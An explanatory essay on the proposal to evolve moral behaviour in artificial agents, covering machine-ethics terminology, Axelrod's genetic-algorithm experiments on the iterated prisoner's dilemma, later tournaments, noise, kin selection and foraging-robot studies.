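# Evolving moral behaviour in artificial agents, and the problem of defining their goal

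## The proposal to grow moral agents instead of programming them

Machine ethics, also called machine morality or artificial morality, tries to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. The field has a practical motive, since software increasingly acts without a person approving each step. The designer of a simple system that works in a narrow setting can list the situations it will meet and program a response to each. No such list is complete for more autonomous systems, and Wallach (2007) argued in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that these machines will need some capacity of their own to assess moral challenges. A machine with that capacity is usually called an artificial moral agent.

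The obvious way to build a moral agent is to write moral rules and make the machine follow them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them, are the best-known attempt. Another proposal is to evolve moral behaviour instead of writing rules for it. Simulated agents play social games with one another. The programmer copies the successful ones with small variations, in the hope that after enough generations the agents will behave morally.

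### Top-down and bottom-up

The philosopher Colin Allen, the consultant Iva Smit, and Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre developed most of the vocabulary for this choice in a series of papers between 2005 and 2008. In *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), they aimed for agents that act as if they were moral agents, and left aside whether a machine could really be one.

In a top-down approach, the builder picks a moral theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, and programs the agent to use it to rank the available actions by how acceptable they are. In a bottom-up approach, the builder supplies an environment and some way of rewarding good conduct in it, and tries to get moral behaviour from evolution or learning without writing moral rules into the agent. The goal, as Wallach put it, "if there is one, functions more as an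 ideal to be discovered".

The problems with programming moral rules show why a bottom-up approach is attractive. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or fail to recommend any. Some principles are also impractical to compute, because the consequences of an action have no natural stopping point. And after about three thousand years, moral philosophers still disagree about whose theory to use. A builder who evolves an agent seems not to have to settle that disagreement first, but still has to decide what to reward.

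"Bottom-up" is a loose label. Wallach was willing to extend it to child development, to Aristotle's idea that people acquire virtue through practice, and even to an engineer tuning a system by hand. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) extend it further in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, counting training on human preferences as fully bottom-up because the system infers its morality from what people do. They place all methods on a line from entirely imposed to entirely inferred morality, and think too few researchers work in the middle. Stenseke argues in a Lund University thesis that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up. The evolutionary version is the most ambitious of these approaches, because its agents must develop moral behaviour without human examples to copy.

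### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing proposed part of this idea in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He suggested that programmers build a program like a child's mind and educate it, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind. He compared the child machine's design to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he hoped that the experimenter would work faster than evolution had. In Turing's version, a person decides which machine is better.

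The biologist E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) supplied another part, the claim that natural selection explains much of social behaviour, including that of humans. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked experts in game theory to submit computer programs to a tournament based on a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Artificial Morality*, treats the tournament as the field's breakthrough because it let researchers study a moral problem without modelling the whole of human moral thought. Axelrod then ran simulations in which high-scoring programs became more common, and later ones in which strategies could mutate.

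The philosophers Peter Danielson and Brian Skyrms took up the method. In 1992 Danielson built what he called virtuous robots for virtual games, and Skyrms ran evolutionary simulations in which agents bargained in ways typical of different approaches to ethics. Meanwhile, artificial life researchers were letting simulated organisms compete and reproduce. Wallach (2007) suggested in a second article that year that if evolution gave humans some of their moral tendencies, programmers may be able to evolve those tendencies again in artificial life forms.

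### The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

The game in Axelrod's tournament was the prisoner's dilemma, and most later work on evolved cooperation uses it or a related game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one set of payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
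| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points should defect. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Two players who reason this way get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

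Researchers treat cooperation here as a stand-in for altruism because, with these payoffs, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and notes that any numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet many times, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Tit for tat is about the simplest strategy that does this. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered it in Axelrod's tournament, and it won.

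In a ten-round match where the players do not know which round is the last, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. A player who always defects gets 4 from tit for tat in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, totalling 22, while tit for tat gets 19. Two constant defectors earn 20 each. So tit for tat never outscores its opponent, but it does well because it scores highly in matches with others like itself.

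Its success therefore depends on which strategies the other players use. In a large population that pairs players at random, where a share *p* plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns 19 + 11*p* on average and constant defection earns 20 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one ninth. Tit for tat earns more and spreads if *p* is higher, and constant defection does if *p* is lower. The encyclopedia entry concludes that playing tit for tat is rational if enough others do, and adds that the repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria. Tit for tat is one of a great many workable norms, including some nasty ones, so winning a tournament does not make it the right way to behave.

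### Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning

A genetic algorithm automates the search for good strategies. It needs each candidate written as a string, which is easy for simple players of this game. The first letter gives the opening move, and the next four give the replies to the four possible previous rounds, in this order: both cooperated, only the other player defected, only the player itself defected, both defected. With C for cooperate and D for defect, tit for tat is CCDCD and constant defection is DDDDD, two of the 32 possible strings.

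The algorithm then runs in a loop:

1. Fill a population with random strings.
2. Let them play one another, and record each one's score. This score is its fitness, the number that decides how many copies of it enter the next generation.
3. Choose parents, with better odds for fitter strings.
4. Cut pairs of parents at some point and swap the tails, which is called crossover, and change an occasional letter at random, which is mutation.
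5. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

Crossover can produce a strategy that is not much like either parent. When it cuts tit for tat and constant defection after the second letter, one of the two offspring is CCDDD. This strategy, which game theorists call the grim trigger, cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Nobody designed it, and the algorithm uses only the scores, with no reference to fairness or forgiveness.

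Reinforcement learning also uses a number, but it changes one agent during its own lifetime. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. In a simple version, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new reward. If it values defection at 2, receives 4 for defecting, and uses a fraction of one tenth, its new estimate is 2.2. Such a learner will drift towards defection when it plays a stream of strangers, because defecting earns one point more than cooperating however often the strangers cooperate. A learner that can take the previous round into account has a reason to learn to cooperate when it plays against tit for tat.

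In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, an individual string never changes. The population changes because some strings leave more copies than others, and the only feedback is a total score at the end of each life. In animals, learning and evolution are largely separate, since offspring do not inherit what a parent learned. Software is more flexible, and Wallach pointed out that if builders could give one system a moral education, they might copy the resulting program instead of educating every other system.

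### The argument in four premises

With these tools in hand, the case for growing moral agents rests on four premises.

1. Human moral dispositions are partly a product of selection on social behaviour.
2. Simulated populations can reproduce that process.
3. The simulation can run fast enough to be useful.
4. Its builders can aim it at moral behaviour.

The argument needs all four. Someone could accept the first two and still be unable to build a moral agent, because the process takes too long or because it produces agents that are good at winning but bad at what people would call ethics. The last possibility worried Wallach. He thought one advantage of computers is that they have no greed unless somebody programs it in, but he conceded that this is a major presumption once the agents evolve, since greed may be essential to evolution. In the loop above, an agent's fitness is its own score.

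### Evidence that selection shaped human morality

The first premise, about humans, is fairly well supported. O'Connor takes five strands of evidence for it from a survey by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Children show strong empathy early. They also grasp norms remarkably early, including the difference between moral norms and conventions. Primates and other animals show pleasure and distress of the kind that underlies concern for others. Emotions play a key role in moral decisions. Sociopaths reason and learn perfectly well but still fail to behave morally because of emotional deficits. This last strand seems the strongest, because it counts directly against the idea that morality is only something intelligent creatures work out or are taught.

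Evolutionary models add to this by showing how a trait that seems to harm the individual could have benefited them. O'Connor's main example is guilt, which leads people to apologise, make amends and even punish themselves. The model starts from a weakness of strategies like tit for tat, in which one accidental defection can leave two well-meaning players stuck retaliating against each other. An apology could end the retaliation, but a cheat can also apologise and then defect again.

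Making apologies costly solves the problem, as the payoffs above show. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection with ten rounds to go, and an apology costs 5 points. A sincere apologiser restores cooperation and earns 30 points instead of 20, which is a net gain of 5 after the apology. A cheat gains 2 extra points from one more betrayal, then falls back into mutual defection and ends up 3 points behind. On this account, guilt is useful because it makes people accept the cost of apologising. O'Connor found in her own modelling work that high costs also reduce the fitness of guilt-prone individuals, which makes guilt less likely to evolve. If others can trust expressions of guilt even slightly, a much smaller cost is enough.

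The main objection to the premise is that culture and upbringing also shape morality. Moral systems differ greatly between societies, so no fixed biology can fully determine them, and some philosophers hold that people learn all or nearly all of their morality. O'Connor thinks the evidence rules out that extreme view. She concludes that biological evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning all contribute, on different timescales, and influence one another. For instance, norms of punishment make guilt more useful, and a tendency to feel guilt makes some norms easier to sustain.

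The first premise still holds despite this, because it includes the word "partly". The second is weaker, because a simulation that copies and mutates strategies imitates only one of O'Connor's three processes. The historical record is also limited. Scientists have bones, tools and comparisons with living primates and hunter-gatherers, and must infer the rest. In a passage from *Moral Machines* set for discussion on Grinnell College's *Developmental Ethics* course page, Wallach and Allen warn that because people understand the original conditions so poorly, an artificial version of the process is likely to be "very sensitive to features beyond humans' control".

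O'Connor also points out that evolutionary models explain behaviour but little of the psychology behind it. If altruistic acts raise fitness, any inner mechanism that produces them will spread. This matters more for machines than for people, because a researcher can study actual humans to find out which mechanism they have, while a builder starting from random strings cannot do the same. O'Connor says it is quite difficult to predict which psychological traits a given environment will produce. Two agents may cooperate equally well in the simulation for different reasons, and then behave differently when used elsewhere.

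There is also the philosophical problem that a behaviour is not right just because it evolved. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, approaches this through David Hume's point that purely factual statements alone never imply a statement about what ought to be, and asks whether agents built by evolution or learning could make genuine moral judgements. Allen, Smit and Wallach asked only for agents that act as if they were moral, so they can put off that question, but they still have to decide which behaviour counts as moral.

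### The two doubts of the originators

Wallach raised two doubts when he introduced evolution as a model for building moral agents, one about the third premise and one about the fourth. The first is that evolution and learning are very slow, even in a computer that can run through many generations in a few seconds. The second is that nobody has said what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how to define that goal so that a self-organising system could use it. Allen and colleagues observed in 2006 that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification. A genetic algorithm ranks its candidates by a number, and Wallach could not see how anyone would define one for the survival of the "most moral".

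## What a genetic algorithm finds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The second premise is that simulated populations can reproduce the process that shaped human social behaviour. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a small version of this. He started with random strings and used a genetic algorithm to evolve them into strategies for the repeated game. The computer scientist John Holland had developed the technique, and by Axelrod's account nobody had yet applied it to game theory. Tit for tat had won both of Axelrod's tournaments, and he did not expect evolution to find anything much better.

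### Writing a strategy as seventy letters

Axelrod's players could remember three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string needs one letter, C or D, for each. For example, one letter fixes the move after three rounds of mutual defection. A match starts without any history, so Axelrod added six letters for both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. The player opens as if those rounds had just taken place. Seventy letters allow about 10²¹ strings, and one run of the experiment could try at most a thousand of them.

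The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. They are in the same order as the 4, 3, 2 and 1 used above, but defecting against a cooperator now earns two points more than mutual cooperation, instead of one.

Axelrod chose eight programs from his second tournament as opponents. A weighted combination of a program's scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variation in scores against the whole field, so the eight could stand in for it. Each generation had 20 individuals, and each individual played one match of 151 moves against each of the eight, for a total of about 24,000 moves. A run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs under identical conditions to see how much the results varied.

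### One generation by hand

The five-letter code from the previous section is enough to show how the breeding works. Suppose the population has four strings, and each plays ten rounds against tit for tat with Axelrod's payoffs.

| String | Behaviour | Score | Matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCCC | Always cooperates | 30 | 2 |
| CCDDD | Grim trigger | 30 | 2 |
| DDDDD | Always defects | 14 | 0 |
| DCDDD | Defects first, then whenever anyone has just defected | 14 | 0 |

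The average score is 22 and the standard deviation is 8. Axelrod gave one mating to an average individual, two to an individual one standard deviation above the average, and none to an individual one standard deviation below. Under this rule, only the top two strings have offspring.

Suppose CCDDD and CCCCC mate, and the program cuts both after the fourth letter and swaps the ends. The children are CCDDC and CCCCD. Game theorists call CCDDC win-stay, lose-shift, because it repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. CCCCD behaves exactly like the constant cooperator, because its last letter applies only after both players defect, which never happens when its other four letters are all C.

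Mutation comes next. Axelrod's rates averaged one crossover and half a mutation per string, so about one letter changes for every two children. If the third letter of CCCCD changes, the string becomes CCDCD, which is tit for tat. The final D, previously unused, now affects play because the player can reach mutual defection.

Axelrod's example crosses seventy C's with seventy D's after the third letter. The chapter misprints the second child as seventy D's. It should be three D's followed by sixty-seven C's.

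### What evolved against fixed opponents

In most runs, the population came to resemble tit for tat. The median individual did as well as tit for tat, which scored 428 against the eight opponents, while 151 rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation would score 453. Five habits appeared in the vast majority of individuals.

| Last three rounds | Evolved move | Axelrod's name for the habit |
|---|---|---|
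| Both cooperated three times | Cooperate | Don't rock the boat |
| Both cooperated twice, then the other defected | Defect | Be provocable |
| The player defected, the other defected back, then both cooperated | Cooperate | Accept an apology |
| The other defected, then both cooperated twice | Cooperate | Forget |
| Both defected three times | Defect | Accept a rut |

Overall, the evolved players' choices matched tit for tat's 95% of the time. That figure alone is limited evidence that evolution had found reciprocity, because most of these players cooperated almost without interruption with seven of the eight opponents. While cooperation is unbroken, a player that always cooperates makes the same choices as tit for tat. The evolved players' habits of retaliating and forgiving are better evidence of reciprocity.

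Many of the other letters were inherited by chance. Axelrod found that letters with little effect on the score could spread through a whole population because they sat on the same string as useful ones, and that different runs settled on different letters. A tit-for-tat player never uses most of its letters. Each of its moves repeats the other player's previous move, so it can reach only 16 of the 64 histories. Selection can't act on the other 48 letters, and nobody can infer from the player's good record what it would do if something unusual brought one of them into use.

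In 11 of the 40 runs, the median individual scored at least 450, Axelrod's threshold for doing substantially better than tit for tat. These players defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to see how the opponent would react. If the opponent could not be exploited, they usually "apologised" and settled into mutual cooperation. One of the eight opponents could be exploited, and they gained more from exploiting it than they lost through reduced cooperation with two others. No program in the tournament had managed to tell opponents apart and exploit the weak one without doing badly against the rest.

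So the best players broke the rule Axelrod had thought most important after the tournaments, which was to be "nice", meaning never to defect first. He did not conclude that they were better than tit for tat in general, because they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions and he thought they would probably do worse elsewhere. If the opponents had also been evolving, the best players would have made the program they exploited rarer, and so lost their advantage.

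The other runs did not reach this solution because reciprocity was a local maximum, a strategy that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. A mutation that makes a tit-for-tat player open with a defection lowers its score unless its string already has the letters it needs to take advantage of the opponent's reaction. If Axelrod had not repeated the experiment so often, he would not have noticed that a better strategy was possible.

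Crossover may help a population find such combinations. When Axelrod gave each child a single parent, most runs still produced players about as good as tit for tat, but only 5 of 40 did substantially better, compared with 11 of 40 when each child had two parents. This difference is just significant in the one-tailed test he used but would not be in a two-tailed test, so the benefit of having two parents is plausible but uncertain.

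### When the population is its own environment

Axelrod then removed the eight fixed opponents and let the 20 individuals play one another. This setup is closer to natural evolution and to the proposal for growing moral agents, because each agent's opponents also evolve. It also introduces frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's fitness depends on how common the other strategies are.

In his ten runs, cooperation and average scores fell together for the first ten or twenty generations. Both then rose as reciprocity spread.

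The initial fall happens because few random strings respond sensibly to the other player's moves. Against a player who cooperates half the time regardless of what its opponent does, constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round and constant cooperation earns 1.5. Defectors therefore multiply until they mostly meet one another and earn 1 point a round.

Reciprocators can now do well even when they are rare. Suppose two tit-for-tat players live among eighteen constant defectors. Each earns 453 points in its match with the other and 150 against each defector, for an average of 166. The defectors average 151. A single tit-for-tat player would average 150, slightly less than the defectors, so the recovery requires at least two reciprocators at once. In a large population with Axelrod's payoffs and 151 rounds, reciprocators do better than defectors once they make up about one in 300 players,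 compared with one ninth in the earlier ten-round example, because a long match gives two reciprocators many more rounds to profit from each other.

Later experiments had similar results. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* had the members of the population play each other, as Axelrod had, and cooperation almost always became dominant. Hourigan and Eck, in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved 100 players for 1,000 generations and averaged the results of 100 trials. Each player was a finite-state machine, a small program that switches between a fixed number of internal states (here twenty), each with one move attached. Mutual cooperation dipped in the first 50 generations and then climbed to about 450,000 of a possible 495,000 games per generation.

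### Why niceness does not last

Hourigan and Eck also tracked the percentage of players that were nice in Axelrod's sense. It stayed near 100% for a while, dropped to nearly zero, and rose again, without settling over the 5,000 generations.

They explained this with a distinction between "smart" cooperators, which retaliate when someone defects, and "dumb" ones, which do not. In a population where everybody cooperates, the two earn the same payoff. Selection therefore favours neither, and mutations that remove the ability to retaliate accumulate by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Eventually a defector appears in a population that cannot defend itself. To check this, Hourigan and Eck scored how reliably the players answered a sudden defection with a defection, and found that this ability could drift even while nearly all of them were nice.

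To remedy this, they turned 15% of the population into constant defectors in every generation. Dumb cooperators now lost out to the defectors, and in the reported run, niceness became stable after about 1,685 generations. It lasted because the players kept meeting defectors. This is inconvenient for anyone building moral agents, because once a population becomes peaceful, it loses the pressure that keeps its members able to deal with a cheat.

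The remedy sometimes failed because niceness never appeared in some populations. Hourigan and Eck therefore arranged twelve populations in a ring and let individuals migrate between neighbours. One population became stable at generation 80, and stability then spread around the ring, reaching the last population at generation 800. In a comparison run without migration, some populations never became stable. They ran each version only once, so the evidence is weak, but the spread from neighbour to neighbour is hard to explain by chance.

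### Training against a larger field

A strategy that beats only eight opponents may do badly against others. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used a public software library to train players against more than 170 opponents. The players included tables like Axelrod's, finite-state machines and small neural networks. Despite the title, they trained most of the players with an evolutionary algorithm, typically with 40 individuals over 500 generations. They trained the rest with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far.

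They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained players took the first eleven places, and tit for tat never won. The best player was an evolved table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. It averaged 2.96 points a round, close to the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns.

Unlike Axelrod's eleven populations of exploiters, the leading players never defected first. They cooperated with other strong players, retaliated quickly, and exploited weaker ones that tried to defect. The larger field probably explains the difference, since Harper and colleagues note that several of the training opponents retaliate harshly. A probing defection lost few points against Axelrod's eight opponents, but it can ruin a player's score against a grim trigger, which then defects for the rest of the match.

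Tit for tat's reputation also depends on the field in which it won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original tournament, won 31%. Players cooperated in 75% of their moves, an unusually high rate, because many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues put the old programs into a field of 272, an evolved table came first again, and Borufsen's program, the best of the old entries, came sixteenth.

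Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies and found no strategy, evolved or not, that did well in all conditions. Evolved players dominated the standard tournaments, but this was to be expected because they had trained against opponents from the same library. The winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. Glynatsi and her co-authors still advise players to be nice and provocable, but they also recommend being clever and "a little envious", which Axelrod had warned against.

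### What changes when players make mistakes

Players in these standard tournaments always carried out the move they intended. With noise, an intended move sometimes flips, as when a message gets lost or a person misreads a gesture. After one such accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough match, all four outcomes become equally common, however rare the mistakes are, and the average falls to 2.25.

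Win-stay, lose-shift, the child from the breeding example, handles this better when it plays a copy of itself. After the accident, both players defect once, get a low payoff, and return to cooperation. Its weakness is that it cooperates every second round against a constant defector. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Wu and Axelrod tested it in 1995 against the entries of the second tournament with 1% noise, and it did poorly. "Generous" tit for tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, and "contrite" tit for tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating, both did well.

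In the more recent tournaments, programs built or trained for noise tend to win. When Harper and colleagues flipped 5% of moves, DBS came first, followed by two players evolved under noise. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed DBS by hand for noisy games. It did not win at 1% noise, but it typically finished first across the tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues with noise of up to 10%. Players evolved under noise also did well without it, while most of those evolved without noise did worse when it was added. This is consistent with the evidence from the unused letters, since mistakes lead to histories that error-free training never reaches.

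Noise also makes successful play less cooperative. When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to the 1980 field, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and the new winner cooperated only 61% of the time. Borufsen's program, which can break out of mutual retaliation, came tenth and beat tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

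A population may evolve a different strategy from the one that wins a tournament. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members always had at least a small chance of making a mistake. Each strategy specified the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. Individuals played a few random partners, then usually compared payoffs with another individual and tended to copy its strategy if it had done better. Occasionally, they switched to a new random strategy instead.

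With 100 individuals, payoffs stayed stuck at low levels in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1%, they reached the maximum in all of them. Where mutual cooperation gave the highest payoff, the winning strategies were nice and able to correct mistakes. This worked even when a cooperating player gave up 99.7% of what the other gained, a far harder condition than in the running example, where the player gives up half.

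Nowak's explanation resembles Hourigan and Eck's. Populations stop cooperating when drift makes the reciprocators too lenient, and start again when mutation supplies enough players similar to tit for tat. A higher mutation rate therefore shortens the periods of defection. In a large population, it also maintains a mixture of strategies that slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation, so the periods of cooperation do not get shorter, as they do in a population of 100. Above a rate of about 5%, mutation overwhelms selection.

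This is the most encouraging result so far for the second premise, because it doesn't require especially favourable payoffs. But the programmer's choices still matter a great deal. Nowak's mutations favoured probabilities close to 0 and 1, and when he drew probabilities evenly from the whole range, the process became much less efficient.

### Cooperation where it pays

All these algorithms selected for points, so cooperation appeared only when it was a good way of getting them. Even a small change in the definition of success can change what evolves. Harper and colleagues trained most of their players to maximise their average score, and these players became nice. The team trained a few others to take over a population of rivals, and two of these evolved a "handshake", a pattern of opening moves that lets such players recognise their own kind and cooperate only with them.

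Changing the rules of the game can have a similar effect. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let players choose their partners and refuse to play with those who had treated them badly. Most populations became almost fully cooperative. But when players tolerated few defections, or when being refused or left alone carried only a small penalty, some populations ended up with every player isolated, and no one was exploited because no one played.

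If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 7 and the others stay at 3, 1 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. But two players who take turns exploiting each other now average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. In simulations of games like this, Nowak found that the populations evolved to take turns. A programmer who wanted steady cooperation in such a game would have to reward it directly. Finocchiaro and Mathias did this in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* by making mutual cooperation an explicit objective of their genetic algorithm.

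## When costly help survives selection

A tit-for-tat player benefits from cooperating when its partner cooperates in return. But much of what people call moral behaviour brings no such benefit. Someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger takes a risk and may get nothing in return. If simulated evolution is to reproduce the process behind human morality, it should also be able to produce help that leaves the helper worse off.

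Biologists distinguish cooperation from altruism. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) defines cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, whereas altruism lowers the helper's own fitness. By this definition, the "cooperate" move in the prisoner's dilemma is altruism in a single round but cooperation between two tit-for-tat players in a long match.

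### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours altruism. A gene that makes its carriers help others can spread if enough of the help goes to other carriers of the gene. Suppose helping costs the helper *c* and gives the recipient *b*, and their relatedness is *r*. Altruism then spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two players are to share the same genes. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 0 for two random members of the population. In the running example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so selection favours cooperation only if relatedness exceeds one half. Selection would make clones cooperate and cousins defect. Siblings are at the threshold, where selection favours neither move.

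The payoffs show why this works. Suppose one agent in ten is a cooperator, and the programmer pairs each agent with a copy of itself 60% of the time and with a random partner otherwise, so relatedness (*r*) is 0.6. A cooperator meets another cooperator 64% of the time and earns 2.28 points on average. A defector meets a cooperator only 4% of the time and earns 2.08. If the programmer lowers relatedness to 0.4, cooperators earn 1.92 and defectors 2.12. The cooperators' advantage is 2*r* − 1, however common they are. When *r* is above 0.5, a few cooperators can therefore spread among defectors without first reaching a minimum share, as tit for tat had to.

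*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) defines relatedness as the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, minus the probability that a defector's partner does. Family ties can raise this number, as does anything else that brings cooperators together. The evolved "handshake" players in the previous section came together by recognising one another's opening moves. Biologists call such a recognisable label a green beard.

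The rule is this simple only because, in the running example, switching to cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cost and benefit depend on the other player's move. Among defectors, switching to cooperation costs 1 point and gives the other player 4, so Hamilton's rule with these numbers predicts that cooperators will spread once relatedness exceeds one quarter. But they need relatedness above one third, because two cooperators who meet get 3 points each rather than the 4 that these numbers imply. Between one third and one half, cooperators and defectors coexist, and above one half cooperators take over completely.

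Biologists have argued for decades about how general the rule is, largely because they define costs and benefits differently. Some fit them to the data with a linear regression. The rule then always holds, so testing it is pointless, as van Veelen points out. Others define them by what would change if one individual behaved differently. The rule can then fail, as it does with Axelrod's payoffs. A reviewer of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* noted that all sides still agree on the basic idea that relatedness can allow altruism to evolve where it otherwise could not.

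### Nowak's five mechanisms

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares five routes to cooperation, including helping relatives. Each route has its own condition, which the third column applies to the running example.

| Mechanism | Condition | With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness | Relatedness above 1/2 | Much of the help reaches copies of the helper's genes. |
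| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the chance of another round | Chance above 1/2 | The recipient can return the favour. |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other's reputation | Chance above 1/2 | Helpers gain a good reputation, and others help those who have one. |
| Networks | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 2 neighbours | Cooperators form clusters and help one another. |
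| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the largest group size and *m* the number of groups | More groups than members in the largest group | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors. |

The condition for direct reciprocity can be checked by comparing scores against tit for tat. If the chance of another round is one half, a match lasts two rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players earn 6 points each. A constant defector playing against tit for tat also earns 6, with 4 in the first round and 2 in the second. If matches last any longer on average, the defector earns less than a tit-for-tat player would.

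These payoffs make the network condition hard to meet. Even on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, cooperation only breaks even. On a square grid, where everyone has four, the benefit would have to be more than four times the cost.

If the condition for kin selection, networks or group selection holds, cooperators do better than defectors whether they are rare or common, but the conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity only ensure that an established population of reciprocators can resist defectors. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, found that the two kinds of reciprocity have the same payoff matrix, and so count four distinct mechanisms instead of five. In their analysis, reciprocity reduces only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while the other three also reduce the danger of being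 exploited.

Reciprocity is cooperation in Floreano and Keller's sense, because helpers get back what they give up. When helpers get nothing back, helping can survive selection only if it mostly benefits other helpers. Experiments with robots have tested whether such help can evolve under that condition.

### Small tokens and large tokens

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved teams of ten foraging robots. Each robot was about the size of a sugar cube and ran on two wheels. The arena was 50 centimetres square, with one white wall and three black ones, and contained six small tokens and four large ones. The robots scored by pushing tokens to the white wall.

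A robot could push a small token alone and earn one point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned one point for each of the ten robots on the team, including those that had not helped. Large tokens were therefore worth ten times as much to the team, but a robot that pushed one got the same single point as for a small token and spent more effort. The robots that ignored large tokens always scored higher than the teammates that pushed them.

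A small neural network controlled each robot. Five infrared distance sensors, two visual inputs and a constant signal fed three hidden neurons, which fed two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The genome stored the strength of each of the network's 32 connections in 8 bits, for a total of 256 bits. No gene coded for helping or for pushing large tokens. The first generation had random genomes and behaved randomly.

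Each population of 100 teams evolved for 300 generations in a physics simulation, and the researchers later transferred evolved controllers to real robots. Each team consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the researchers bred from either the best-scoring individuals or the best-scoring teams. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

Unrelated robots selected as individuals collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Clones mainly collected large tokens. Because all ten clones carry the same genome, a large token earns that genome ten points and a small token one, even though the robots that push a large token gain no advantage over their teammates. Unrelated robots also favoured large tokens when the researchers selected whole teams, because differences within a team no longer affected who reproduced. These teams still scored lower than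 the clones because a good genome could end up in a bad team.

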